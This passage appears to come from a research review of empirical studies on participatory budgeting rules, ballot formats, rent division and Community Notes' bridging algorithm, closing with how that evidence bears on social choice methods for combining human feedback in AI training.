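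Hänggli Fricker and colleagues then asked whether a fair process can make up for losing. Among people who considered the 2020 vote fair, losers accepted the decision significantly less than winners did, which supports the conclusion that fairness does not fully compensate for losing. However, losers who thought the vote fair tended to accept the decision more than losers, and even winners, who thought it unfair. Neither difference was statistically significant, but only eight losers considered the vote fair, so the study could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

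The Fribourg experiment gives better evidence about causes because each student read randomly assigned scenarios. The scenarios differed in who proposed the projects, whether and how people voted, and whether the student's preferred project won. Haenggli Fricker and Weil (2023), in *How innovation in participation could increase legitimacy*, found that students considered a decision more legitimate when citizens helped set the agenda, when citizens voted with a method that records preferences in more detail, and when the student's preferred project won. The new forms of participation did not close the gap in perceived legitimacy between winners and losers.

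A new procedure can improve losers' opinion of a decision without narrowing the gap between their ratings and those of winners. If the average rating rises from 7 to 8 among winners and from 4 to 5 among losers, the gap is still three points. A city that wants to know whether a procedure helps losers should therefore compare their ratings with those of losers under the old procedure, rather than with those of current winners.

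### The procedure or the result

According to procedural fairness theory, people are more willing to accept unwelcome decisions if authorities reach them fairly, partly because fair treatment shows people that they are valued. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) agrees with central parts of the theory but argues that democratic governments can do little to increase acceptance through procedures, and that the main influence on acceptance is how favourable the result is.

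Losing also affects how people see the procedure. In a separate study combining a survey experiment with a real case, Esaiasson found that people reward politicians who listen and explain their decisions, as long as they believe the politicians paid attention. People who had lost on the policy found it hard to believe that politicians had done so. If the same happens in participatory budgeting, a question about fairness will partly measure whether the respondent's projects won.

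Other research gives procedures more weight. In *Shifting the power balance?*, a study of local government, participants considered decisions more legitimate when citizens took part than when representatives decided alone. They liked it most when citizens and government decided together. Hänggli Fricker and colleagues also cite Werner and Marien's *Process vs. Outcome?* as evidence that people value both the process and the result. In one of its experiments, participants imagined that their municipality was deciding whether to open a centre for 150 refugees. Opponents of such a centre have far more at stake than someone whose proposed flower bed isn't funded, so the balance between process and result could easily differ in participatory budgeting.

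The political scientist Michael Strebel describes a long-running debate between scholars who find that citizens value participation for its own sake and those who think that citizens mainly care about results. Both views could be partly right, but most of this research compares decisions with and without public participation, which is a large and visible difference. Replacing the greedy rule with Equal Shares is a smaller change, because the same people vote on the same projects and only the count differs. If participation has a modest effect on acceptance, the direct effect of a different count is probably smaller.

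Equal Shares can also affect acceptance indirectly, by changing who gets what they voted for. In Aarau, the average voter's representation score was 58 percent under Equal Shares and would have been 41 percent under the greedy rule. If people mainly judge a rule by its results, this is a good reason to expect more of them to prefer Equal Shares. But the benefit depends on local circumstances. In Amsterdam, a majority was slightly worse off under Equal Shares in Nelissen's recount, so judging by results could make it less popular than the greedy rule.

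The Aarau data could help separate these explanations. The researchers have the ballot and preferred outcome of each of the 252 linked voters, so they can identify the people whose own projects would have done better under the greedy rule. If most of that group still chose Equal Shares, they were probably considering more than their own result. The views of the bee project's supporters suggest this, but many of them may have gained more from their other choices than they lost on the bee project.

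## Laboratory and online experiments on voting rules

Aarau's surveys could not isolate the effect of the counting rule, because every resident voted under Equal Shares. In an experiment, researchers can choose who sees which ballot, result or explanation. But the winning projects are not built, and most participants are students or paid online workers, who have little reason to mind if a project they chose loses.

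### Two outcomes for an imaginary budget in Zurich

*Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* describes the experiment most closely connected to Aarau, which took place in March 2023, three months before the town voted. In it, 180 students from Zurich's two main universities divided an imaginary CHF 60,000 among 24 projects in the city. The projects covered four districts and three topics, and each cost either CHF 5,000 or CHF 10,000. Only 16 of the students had heard of participatory budgeting before.

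After voting with six kinds of ballot, the students rated two lists of winners. List A came from the greedy rule and list B from Equal Shares, but the students saw only the labels A and B. The researchers produced both lists from the votes of 200 artificial voters rather than the students' own votes. One group of students saw lists based on artificial voters who chose at random, while the other group's lists were based on artificial voters who strongly preferred projects in a particular district and on a particular topic.

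| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Greedy rule | Equal Shares | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 2.83 | 3.44 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Fairness, before an explanation | 2.99 | 3.61 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Fairness, after an explanation | 2.97 | 3.93 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

The last column divides each difference by the typical spread of the ratings, using the published standard deviations. Differences of 0.56 and 0.65 are usually considered medium-sized, and 1.03 is large. All three are far too big to be due to chance.

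The researchers also report that 87 percent of students considered the Equal Shares list fairer before any explanation, but this figure probably includes students who rated both lists equally. If 87 percent had rated Equal Shares at least one point higher, the other 13 percent would have had to rate the greedy list almost two points higher, on average, for the overall difference to be 0.62.

Every student rated both lists, so the gap can't come from one group being more generous than another. But the comparison uses only two pairs of lists, and accidental features of a list can affect its ratings. With the random voters, the greedy list spent CHF 25,000 each in the north and the south, CHF 10,000 in the west and nothing in the east, while Equal Shares spent at least CHF 10,000 in every district. The students could easily notice this, because the table of results showed each project's district.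 Yet an eastern bike lane project had 24 votes, as many as three of the projects on the greedy list. If the researchers had broken that tie differently, the east would have received something under both rules.

The students could earn up to CHF 20 extra, depending on how much money the final result gave to projects they had chosen. This rewarded choosing projects they expected others to support, though few students seem to have voted that way. They rated the importance of a project's chance of winning at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for its topic. Their payment didn't depend on how they rated lists A and B, so those ratings are opinions about a hypothetical case.

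People with nothing to lose may judge fairness more impartially, but they don't feel the disappointment that makes losers' consent difficult. The experiment's closest measure of that disappointment is the correlation between how fair students considered a list and how many of their chosen projects it funded. This was 0.21 for the greedy list and only 0.02 for Equal Shares. The researchers suggest that Equal Shares encourages a more community-minded view, but with 180 students, the difference could be due to chance. Students also agreed more with each other about the Equal Shares list, so their judgments varied less, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

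A better test would randomly assign people to the losing side, and the experiment's registered plan included such a test. Students were first going to vote in a virtual city whose three districts held 10, 30 and 60 percent of the population, and they would be randomly assigned to a minority or the majority. The published paper mentions a three-district city only in a practice round and reports no results from it. It therefore remains unknown whether people in a small district would judge Equal Shares differently from people in a large one.

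### Three ways to explain the count

After the first ratings, the researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups and gave each group a different explanation. The fairness ratings below run from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral.

| Explanation | Greedy rule, before and after | Equal Shares, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A short description and diagram of each rule | 0.11 to 0.16 | 0.54 to 1.03 |
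| A graph of how much money went to each voter's choices | slightly below 0 to slightly above 0 | 0.63 to 0.80 |
| Pie charts of spending by district and topic | about 0 to −0.31 | 0.64 to 0.97 |

The rating of Equal Shares rose by 0.49 among students given a description of the rules, by 0.33 among those shown the pie charts and by 0.17 among those shown the graph. Each group had only about 60 students, and the paper reports no test of the differences between groups, so the order could change if someone repeated the experiment. No group rated the lists twice without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from having more time to think about the lists.

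Only the pie charts clearly hurt the greedy rule. They showed each rule's spending beside the distribution of the artificial voters, which encourages people to judge the result by how proportional it is, and Equal Shares was designed to be proportional. A chart of how many votes the funded projects received would have been just as accurate and might have helped the greedy rule.

Among the students who read the descriptions, 87 percent said they understood the greedy rule well, and 49 percent said the same of Equal Shares, a figure similar to Aarau's. Even those who said they understood Equal Shares had read a simplified description. According to that description, the rule starts with the projects that have the most votes, checks whether their supporters can pay, and divides the cost equally. It left out the completion step and how a project's effective vote count falls when its supporters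 run short of money. A council would find these parts hardest to defend to the supporters of a popular losing project.

In the laboratory, the fairness gap between the rules grew by about half after an explanation. Explanations seem to have mattered less in Aarau, probably because many people there had already read about the rule.

This experiment helped Aarau choose its ballot and counting rule, and the explanation that residents read on the city's website drew on the description given to students. After the vote, the city also published figures for spending by district, modelled on the experiment's pie charts. Figures of this kind had lowered students' opinion of the greedy rule, and residents could see the city's figures at about the time of the exit survey.

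Majorities favoured Equal Shares in both the laboratory and the town, but the town's result is not an independent confirmation. The two studies shared explanations, and four of the Zurich paper's six authors also worked on the evaluation by Pournaras and colleagues. A fifth, Dominik Peters, helped to invent Equal Shares.

### Which ballot people prefer

The Zurich students also ranked the six ballots by how strongly they would recommend each to a city. The table lists the ballots in the order every student used them.

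| Ballot | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Choose any number of projects | 4.93 |
| Choose five projects | 3.93 |
| Distribute 5 points | 4.38 |
| Distribute 10 points | 3.11 |
| Choose five projects and rank them | 2.31 |
| Choose five projects and distribute 10 points among them | 2.36 |

Students preferred ballots that let them say how much they liked each project. But the ballots came in a fixed order, and later ones also did better, with only small exceptions, so the effect of the ballot format cannot be separated from the effect of the order. The researchers point out that students did not find the later ballots easier, which counts against a simple practice effect. Students may still have felt that a later ballot described their preferences better because they had spent longer forming them.

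*Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (Fairstein, Benadè and Gal, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion about ballots from a much larger experiment. The researchers recruited just over 1,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants voted in an imaginary city, with projects and costs taken from real participatory budgets. Each person was randomly assigned one of six ballots and one of four elections, with about 75 people per combination. Participants who chose a limited number of projects finished fastest and found their ballot easiest. They were also the most likely to feel that it captured their preferences, well ahead of those who distributed 100 points.

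This is surprising because points contain more information. A voter's five favourite projects can be worked out from their points, but their points can't be worked out from a list of five favourites. Fairstein and colleagues suggest that some participants confused ease of use with expressiveness, or didn't think about alternatives because they had seen only one ballot. The Zurich students had seen six, so they could notice what a simple ballot left out. Residents in a real election usually see one, so the larger experiment is probably a better guide to how they will feel about a ballot, and the Zurich experiment to what they would choose after trying several.

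People's liking for a detailed ballot also varies with the subject and with how sure they are of their views. Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and colleagues (2024), in *How voting rules impact legitimacy*, ran a preregistered experiment with 120 people, mostly in their twenties, in July 2021. Participants voted on colours and then on four questions about Covid-19, such as lockdowns and vaccines, each with five possible answers. They used four methods:

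- Majority voting: choose one answer.
- Combined approval voting: approve, disapprove or stay neutral on each answer.
- Range voting: give each answer a score from 0 to 4.
- The modified Borda count: rank as many answers as you like, with fewer points available to people who rank fewer.

The winner depended on the method for three of the four Covid-19 questions, and the question about intensive care had three different winners.

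Participants then rated, from 0 to 4, whether they would comply with each method's result and accept it as fair. For colours, all four methods had a median of 3. For Covid-19, majority voting had a median of 1 and the other three methods had a median of 3. Hausladen and colleagues conclude that legitimacy depends on context and that people value detailed ballots more when the issue is serious and divisive.

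The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion, because all participants voted on colours first and used the four methods in the same order, from simplest to most complex. By the time they rated the methods for Covid-19, they had more experience with the detailed ballots and may have grown less satisfied with choosing a single answer. Asking half of them about Covid-19 first would have helped separate the effect of the subject from that of practice.

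The researchers also compared people who kept the same favourite answer under all four methods with people who didn't. Those with settled preferences gave range voting a median of 4 and majority voting a median of 1, while the others gave them medians of 3 and 2. This makes sense, since people unsure which lockdown policy they prefer gain little from being able to score all five. But the researchers did not assign people to these groups, and participants who were concentrating harder may have both voted more consistently and appreciated the detailed ballots more.

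The ratings apply to ballots rather than counting rules, and the experiment did not test how winning or losing affected the ratings. It therefore can't show whether a more detailed ballot would help people accept a decision they dislike. It does give a reason for caution in applying legitimacy scores from one subject to another.

### How stable the winners are

Fairstein and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much the winners depend on the ballot and on who votes. They randomised the ballot but not the rule, and instead counted each group's votes under both the greedy rule and Equal Shares, as in the recounts from Wieliczka and Aarau.

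To imitate low turnout, the researchers repeatedly drew 40 voters at random from each group and counted only their ballots. On average, only 58 people per group had passed an attention check, so the samples overlapped heavily, but the researchers also tried samples of 10, 20 and 30. Under Equal Shares, most projects won or lost almost every time, whichever ballot format people had used. The greedy rule's winners varied much more from sample to sample. The main exception was a ballot format that asks voters to fill the whole budget, which made the greedy rule nearly as stable as Equal Shares in some elections.

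Stability alone doesn't show that a voting rule is good, because a rule can be stable by giving little weight to votes. One of the experiment's elections had a budget of 500,000 and ten projects that each cost between 24,000 and 320,000. A rule that ignored the ballots and funded the cheapest projects first would choose the same six every time.

The version of Equal Shares in this experiment chooses projects with a low cost per vote. When some projects cost ten times as much as others, cost can easily outweigh differences in support, and the researchers observe that expensive projects rarely won under this version. The greedy rule they compared it with ignored cost when ranking projects. Some of the extra stability of Equal Shares may therefore have come from choosing projects by cost per vote rather than from giving voters equal shares.

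The Zurich experiment offers a partial check because it included a greedy rule that divides votes by cost. Switching between ballots changed the status of 1.7 projects on average under the ordinary greedy rule, 1.8 under the version that divides by cost, and 1.1 under Equal Shares. Dividing by cost didn't make the greedy rule more stable, which suggests that equal shares themselves add some stability. However, the most expensive projects in Zurich cost only twice as much as the cheapest, so cost could influence the results less. The data from the larger experiment are public, so anyone could run the same check on elections with a wider range of costs.

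The result on turnout is also of limited use to cities. If 30 percent of residents support a project, its share among 40 randomly chosen voters will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 1 point among 1,700 voters, roughly the number in Aarau. A real election is therefore large enough to remove most of this random variation under any rule. The bigger problem is that nonvoters differ from voters. If few young parents vote, a rule can keep producing the same winners while neglecting playgrounds. Fairstein and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation assumes everyone in the population is equally likely to vote.

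It's also uncertain whether paid online workers vote like residents. The researchers gave each participant a random home on the city map and described real projects, but the participants would not use the dog park or the public toilet. *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024), which published a collection of ballots for research on voting methods, raises this as an objection to using online workers at all. The objection matters more for the finding about which ballot people like than for the comparison of counting rules, since both rules received the same artificial votes. Still, if real residents have stronger local loyalties than the participants did, both rules could be more or less stable than they were in the experiment.

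### Choosing for other people

Researchers can have people make a spending decision themselves instead of asking them to judge a rule's result. Rosenfeld and Talmon (2021), in *What Should We Optimize in Participatory Budgeting?*, asked 60 Israeli and 40 Polish students to imagine managing a shopping mall with five shops and a grant of 10 million shekels. A table showed how much each of five projects would cost and how much it would increase each shop's revenue. The students chose between five spending plans, each calculated by a different method.

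Plans that maximised the product of the shops' gains were the most popular, receiving 37 percent of choices in Israel and 41 percent in Poland. This method favours balanced gains, because two shops gaining 5 each have a product of 25, while gains of 9 and 1 have the same total but a product of only 9. Plans that maximised total revenue received about 30 percent. Plans from two proportional methods, which are designed to give each group of voters a fair share of the outcome, together received only about 12 percent in each country, compared with the 40 percent expected from random choice.

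Rosenfeld and Talmon conclude that some modern methods for participatory budgeting don't match what ordinary people want. This is a useful warning for advocates of proportional voting, although Equal Shares wasn't one of the methods tested. The comparison also put the proportional methods at a disadvantage, because they used only a list of each shop's three best projects, while the other three methods used the exact revenue figures. The students could see those figures, so plans made without them would often look worse to them.

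A second experiment addresses how to score a list of winners. Students imagined managing a block of flats in which each resident had approved two or three projects. One group of 40 chose between plans that each maximised a different total across the residents. They chose the plan with the highest number of approved projects per resident in 49 percent of cases, and the plan that gave the most residents at least one approved project in 41 percent. They chose the plan that maximised money spent on approved projects in only 3 percent.

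Those preferences match the measures on which Equal Shares did well in Wieliczka. The money-based plan was less unpopular with another group of 40, who chose between plans that multiplied residents' benefits instead of adding them. It received 22 percent of choices, against 38 percent for the plan based on the number of projects. The buildings had only three to six residents, and all the participants were students recruited through computing and information science courses, who may well care less about cost than a city treasurer would.

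### Accepting a decision after losing

*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to a decision that goes against them, which none of the earlier experiments did. It varied how participants learned about other voters, not the method of counting votes. The 181 participants, all in the United States, voted on three proposals, such as a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Whatever they chose, they then read that the decision had gone the other way, so the experiment cannot compare losers with winners.

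The researchers varied whether participants had earlier spent about 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and political views, and whether they saw a map of the people interviewed, arranged by how strongly an AI model predicted each person would support the proposal. Those who saw the map explored the profiles of at least three people with different views, which included recordings of those people describing their experiences.

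People who saw the map trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations (90 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 1.01). They were also somewhat more willing to abide by the decision, but that effect was about half as large and less certain. Their support for the policies hardly changed. If the effect on trust is real, it is close to what losers' consent requires, because people trusted a decision more while still disagreeing with it.

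The AI interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had little effect on most other measures. It also weakened the effect of the map, whose estimated effect on trust was only 0.18 among interviewed participants. Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had invested more in the process reacted worse when they lost. This is plausible, and it would be a problem for cities that hope deeper participation will make losing easier to accept.

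However, the evidence about the interview is weaker than the evidence about the map. The participants who had done the interview had agreed to return a week later, while the others were new recruits. The two groups may have differed from the start in patience or interest in politics. The researchers adjusted for age, education, political orientation and several other characteristics, but these may not capture such differences.

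The experiment also compared the map only with a short notice giving the majority vote, the decision and a brief justification. Some participants who saw the notice later said in interviews that the process felt opaque or even rigged. A plain table of votes with a few written comments might have achieved much of the same improvement at far lower cost, but the experiment didn't test one.

The researchers had also staged the result, choosing which profiles each participant saw so that the map matched the announced decision. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw mostly opponents, and opponents saw mostly supporters. The opinions shown were real, and people who saw the map trusted the outcome more than people who didn't, even though the researchers had arranged the majority. A city could use the same kind of display to explain an honest count or to make a dishonest one more convincing, and a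 survey of trust would not distinguish between these uses.

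## Controlled comparisons inside live systems

Researchers who study real elections don't have to rely on students and online workers, but a city that has promised to honour residents' votes has little freedom to experiment with the result. Most researchers have therefore made comparisons that don't affect the official result, for example by asking people to vote a second time on a ballot that doesn't count.

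### Second ballots in American cities

A team at Stanford University hosts free voting software for participatory budgeting. Local governments and foundations, mostly in the United States, have used it for more than 150 votes since 2014. In some of these votes, with the organiser's permission, people who have submitted their official ballot can fill in a second one listing the same projects. The team uses the second ballot only for research, so it does not affect what the city funds.

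*Knapsack Voting for Participatory Budgeting* (2020), by Ashish Goel and colleagues, reports on two elections with random assignment, a youth vote in Boston with 2,600 voters and a vote in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with 3,273. On the usual official ballot, voters tick up to a fixed number of projects. The paper's main alternative is the knapsack ballot, on which voters can choose as many projects as they like, as long as the total cost fits the budget. A bar on the screen shows how much of the budget they have used. After the official ballot, each person had a 50 percent chance of seeing the knapsack ballot. The others saw four pairs of projects and chose the one in each pair that they thought would bring the community more benefit per dollar.

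| | Boston, 2015 | Cambridge, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects on the ballot | 10 | 23 |
| Median time, official ballot | 61 seconds | 213 seconds |
| Median time, knapsack ballot | 70 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Median time, four pairs | 14 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Voters who completed the knapsack ballot | 7% | 30% |
| Voters who completed the pairs | 10% | 40% |
| Average cost of a winner, official ballot | 27% of budget | 15% of budget |
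| Average cost of a winner, knapsack ballot | 18% of budget | 10% of budget |

The knapsack times were short partly because people had already read about the projects. Boston made knapsack voting its official method in 2016, again with ten projects, and the median voter on the digital ballot still took only 86 seconds. About nine in ten voters that year instead ranked four projects by value for money on a paper ballot, and their rankings produced the same winners as the digital votes.

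In 2015, the average winning project was about a third cheaper with the knapsack ballot. But only about 180 people in Boston completed that ballot, and if the official figure covers all 2,600 voters, some of the difference could come from who was willing to vote twice. *Rank, Pack, or Approve*, which Goel wrote with Lodewijk Gelauff, avoids this problem by comparing two ballots from the same person, across 17 elections and 5,236 voters. In 13 of the elections, the projects people chose were more expensive on average when they ticked a fixed number of projects. They were cheaper in two elections, and there was no clear difference in the other two. The average gap was about 4 percent of the budget.

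The knapsack ballot doesn't necessarily make people frugal. The most expensive project each voter chose cost significantly more on the ticking ballot in five elections and significantly less in another five. Gelauff and Goel suggest that the difference between the ballots comes from voters' cheaper choices. On a knapsack ballot, someone who has used $900,000 of a $1 million budget can only add a project that costs $100,000 or less, while someone with one tick left on a ticking ballot can add a project of any cost.

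The ticking ballot came first in 16 of the 17 elections, so the order could also have affected people's choices. But in the one election that reversed the order, the gap went the same way and was among the largest, at 12 percent of the budget. People also seem to have taken the second ballot seriously. Across all ballot types, the average voter's official choices overlapped with their own second ballot at least as much as with 91 percent of the second ballots in the same election.

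Random assignment was most useful for checking whether a complicated ballot makes voters give up. Across 121 official ballots, elections with knapsack voting had a higher share of voters who gave up, but cities that choose an unusual ballot may also recruit different voters. In the few elections where the software randomly assigned either a knapsack or a ranking ballot as the second vote, people took longer over the knapsack ballot but were less likely to abandon it. The ranking ballot may have confused some voters because it looks much like the ticking ballot they had just completed. Gelauff and Goel consider the question open.

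The pairs came from other voters in the same election, so they offer a rough test of which ballot gives better results. Goel and colleagues calculated a score for each set of winners: the share of these judgments that favoured giving money to the winners minus the share that favoured giving it to the losers. In Cambridge the score was 0.30 for the official winners and 0.40 for the knapsack winners, a difference well beyond the margin of error. In Boston the scores were 0.20 and 0.26, a difference that could be due to chance. However, voters judged the pairs on benefit per dollar, which draws attention to cost just as the knapsack ballot does. If they had been asked only which project they wanted more, the official winners might have done better.

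All this concerns the ballot. The platform uses the greedy rule for both kinds, so none of these experiments tests an alternative to it.

### Two ways to divide the rent

The non-profit website Spliddit provided a comparison of rent-division rules on real cases. It operated from 2014 to 2022, according to *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024). Housemates entered a value for each room, with each person's values adding up to the total rent. The software then assigned the rooms and set the prices so that nobody would prefer another room at its price, which economists call an envy-free division.

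Rent can usually be divided in many envy-free ways. Suppose two people share a flat that costs $1,000. Ana values the large room at $700 and the small one at $300, while Ben values both at $500. Ana should get the large room, and any price for it between $500 and $700 is envy-free. At $500, Ana pays $200 less than the room is worth to her and Ben gains nothing. At $600, each of them gains $100. The $600 price follows the maximin rule, which picks the envy-free prices that make the smallest gain as large as possible.

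Gal and colleagues (2017), in *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?*, invited 344 people who had used Spliddit in 2015 to compare the maximin division of their own rent with an arbitrary envy-free one. Forty-six took part and were paid $10 each. They saw the two divisions in random order, with other people's names changed and those people's room values slightly altered for privacy. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how happy they were with their own room and price, and how fair the division was to everyone else. They rated the maximin division significantly higher on both questions, in households of two, three and four people.

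In one household of three, the arbitrary division charged a tenant $2,382 for a room he valued at $2,403, a gain of $21, while a housemate gained $825. Under the maximin rule, each of the three gained $344. This is a large improvement, but the arbitrary division is a weak baseline, because nobody looking for a fair division would choose its prices if they knew about the maximin ones. A diagram also showed everyone's values beside the prices, which made the inequality easy to see.

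Surprisingly, people preferred their own deal under the maximin rule, even though both divisions gave everyone the same room, so any money one housemate saved came from another and the average saving across a household was zero. Perhaps gaining $300 is more noticeable to people who are barely better off than losing it is to people with a large gain. With only 46 participants, the sample may also by chance have included more of the people who gained.

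The study used real rooms and mostly real values, which makes it more realistic than asking students about an imaginary shopping mall. But the ratings didn't change anyone's rent. Everyone got a room, so the study can't show how people react when a rule leaves them with nothing.

### What a displayed note does

Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets volunteers on X (formerly Twitter) write short notes correcting or adding context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and a rule for combining the ratings determines which notes everyone sees. At first a note needed "helpful" ratings from at least 84 percent of its raters, so a political camp that supplied most of the ratings could get its own notes displayed.

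On 28 February 2022 the company replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model behind it, which predicts each rating as follows:

rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, i(rater) is how lenient the rater is, and i(note) is the note's own helpfulness. The two f terms are viewpoints, which the software infers from past ratings. Suppose some raters have a viewpoint of +1 and others −1. If only the first group likes a note, the model can give the note a viewpoint of +0.5, which raises the first group's predicted ratings and lowers the second's, so the note's helpfulness can stay low. If both groups like it, no viewpoint can raise both predictions, so the helpfulness score has to go up. The fitting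 procedure also penalises large helpfulness scores five times as heavily as large viewpoints, so high ratings are attributed to shared viewpoints where possible. A note appears if its helpfulness reaches 0.40. The current system is more elaborate and, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), also requires a note's viewpoint to be between −0.5 and 0.5.

Most evaluations measure what happens to a post once a note appears. In the original randomised test, some users saw notes during their normal use of Twitter and others didn't. Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked for the company, report that people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts. This is good evidence that notes change behaviour, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bridging algorithm, because the control group saw no notes at all, rather than notes chosen by the old rule.

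*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) measured how notes affected a post's total engagement and spread, including the effect of people never seeing the post because fewer others shared it. The researchers tracked 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, and a note appeared on 6,757 of them. For each of those, they combined several posts without a displayed note into a "synthetic control" that had spread in almost the same way until the note appeared, then compared how the two spread over the next 48 hours.

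| | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 46.1% | 11.6% |
| Likes | 44.1% | 13.3% |
| Replies | 21.9% | 6.9% |
| Views | 13.5% | 5.5% |

The second column is much smaller because notes arrive late. The two figures for reposts imply that about three-quarters of reposts had already happened by the time a note appeared. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of research on the system, cites an average delay of about 24 hours, though almost all misleading posts in the same data had received a debunking reply within two hours. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), Chuai, Renault and colleagues found no detectable fall in users' misleading posts after a note had corrected them.

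### Does bridging choose better notes?

To isolate the effect of the bridging rule, researchers need to compare the notes it chooses with notes chosen by majority vote. Comparing platforms won't isolate it, because every system of this kind that *Beyond Community Notes* (2025) examined uses bridging.

Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users in December 2021, showing them a misleading tweet either alone or with a note. Notes chosen by bridging made people 41 percent less likely to agree with the tweet, compared with 22 percent for notes that had passed the old 84 percent test. Democrats rated the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about 10 points.

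The gap of 41 to 22 probably exaggerates the benefit. The researchers randomised whether people saw a note, not which rule had chosen it, so the two rules' notes were often attached to different tweets, some of which may have been easier to correct. The survey included only 38 notes. The team also used these results to choose among several algorithms, and the best performer in such a comparison tends to owe part of its result to chance. When they tested the chosen algorithm on new notes in April 2022, the effect was 26 percent. Those notes had to meet a lower threshold than notes shown to the public, which may explain part of the drop. The April survey also had no majority-vote notes for comparison.

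Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, instead compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. A banner had told contributors that a majority would no longer decide, so they may have rated notes differently under the new rule. Unlike a recount, this comparison includes any such change.

On a scale where 1 is a perfect split, contributors' division into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32 to 39 percent. Ten independent evaluators also judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). The paper's discussion describes the switch as associated with more helpful notes, which is a stronger claim than this result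 supports. However, 160 notes is a small sample, and the test could easily have missed a real improvement.

The timing is another difficulty, because Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, which may have changed what people posted about and whom they disagreed with. The number of contributors was also growing. Bertani and colleagues found the same fall in polarisation among people who had contributed in both periods, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation, but the war affected long-standing contributors too.

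Bridging also has a drawback that does not show up in a comparison of displayed notes. It settles the status of fewer notes than the majority rule did, and good notes that never appear can't help readers and may discourage the people who wrote them. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) compares notes with scores just above and just below 0.40, which should be of almost equal quality, and its results suggest that authors lose motivation when fewer notes get published. A fair test would measure both the quality of the notes each rule displays and the number of misleading posts it leaves without a note.

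### Random assignment of binding rules

*Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (2022) randomised the voting rule in a vote with real consequences, though on a very small scale. Puppe and Rollmann invited 510 students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, in 30 groups of 17, to divide €100 per group between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Half the groups used the average of the proposed amounts and half used the median. In one median group, only three people voted, proposing €85, €100 and €100 for the workshop, so it received €100. The average would have given it €95.

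The researchers expected the average to attract more voters, because every vote moves it at least slightly. Turnout was 29 percent with the average and 26 percent with the median, a difference that could easily be chance. With so few people, the true effect of using the average could be anywhere from lowering turnout by about 5 points to raising it by about 11.

The votes themselves are more useful for evaluating recounts like those in Wieliczka and Aarau, which assume that residents would have cast similar ballots under another rule. Averaging gives voters a reason to exaggerate, since someone who wants €60 for the workshop but expects the others to give it more can lower the result by voting for zero. The median leaves much less scope for this. Yet the votes in the two halves of the experiment did not differ significantly, and only 5 of the 74 people who voted under the average said they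 had misstated their preference. In laboratory versions of the same choice, participants had consistently voted strategically. The experiment gives the recounts' assumption some support, but the students voted only once, under an unfamiliar procedure and with little at stake.

Researchers can also randomise whole communities. In Indonesia, Benjamin Olken randomly assigned villages to choose public projects either by a vote or at a meeting, and Andrew Beath and colleagues ran a similar trial in Afghanistan. Those trials changed how residents took part, which is a much bigger step than counting the same ballots differently. The evaluations of Equal Shares in Wieliczka, Świecie, Aarau and Winterthur used no random assignment.

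A trial of counting rules would need many more places. Suppose average satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 typically varies by 0.8 points between towns, and the better rule raises it by half a point. Researchers would then need about 80 towns, half under each rule, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Equal Shares had only seven known users by the spring of 2025. Assigning individual residents to different rules wouldn't help, because everyone in a town shares one budget. Even if a town counted its ballots under both rules, residents would experience only the list of projects it built. X, by contrast, decides on thousands of notes and could choose the rule for each post at random.

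Councils also have political reasons to refuse. Supporters of a popular losing project would learn that it had lost because their district was randomly assigned a rule that worked against it. Even in Aarau, where one rule applied to everybody, fewer than half of the surveyed voters said it was fair that a more popular project could lose.

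## How far the civic evidence supports social choice in AI training

Conitzer and colleagues expect three benefits if developers use social choice methods to combine human feedback. AI systems would be fairer, because they would take more people's views into account. Feedback would be more accurate on questions of fact, because a diverse group is less likely to overlook something important. And more people would accept the resulting system.

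Civic deployments support the claim about fairness most strongly. In the Polish recounts, Equal Shares left fewer voters without a funded project, and sortition algorithms provably improve the odds for the volunteers least likely to be drawn. The surveys in Aarau are relevant to acceptance, but they had no control group.

Cities provide almost no evidence on whether voting produces accurate answers, because a vote on benches and bike paths has no correct answer to check. Conitzer and colleagues rely instead on research into "epistemic democracy", the study of voting as a way to settle questions of fact. The basic result is that if 101 people each have an independent 60 percent chance of answering a yes/no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for three people. If each person has a 40 percent chance, a majority of the 101 will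 almost always be wrong. The benefit therefore depends on having many raters who are better than chance and don't share the same misconceptions.

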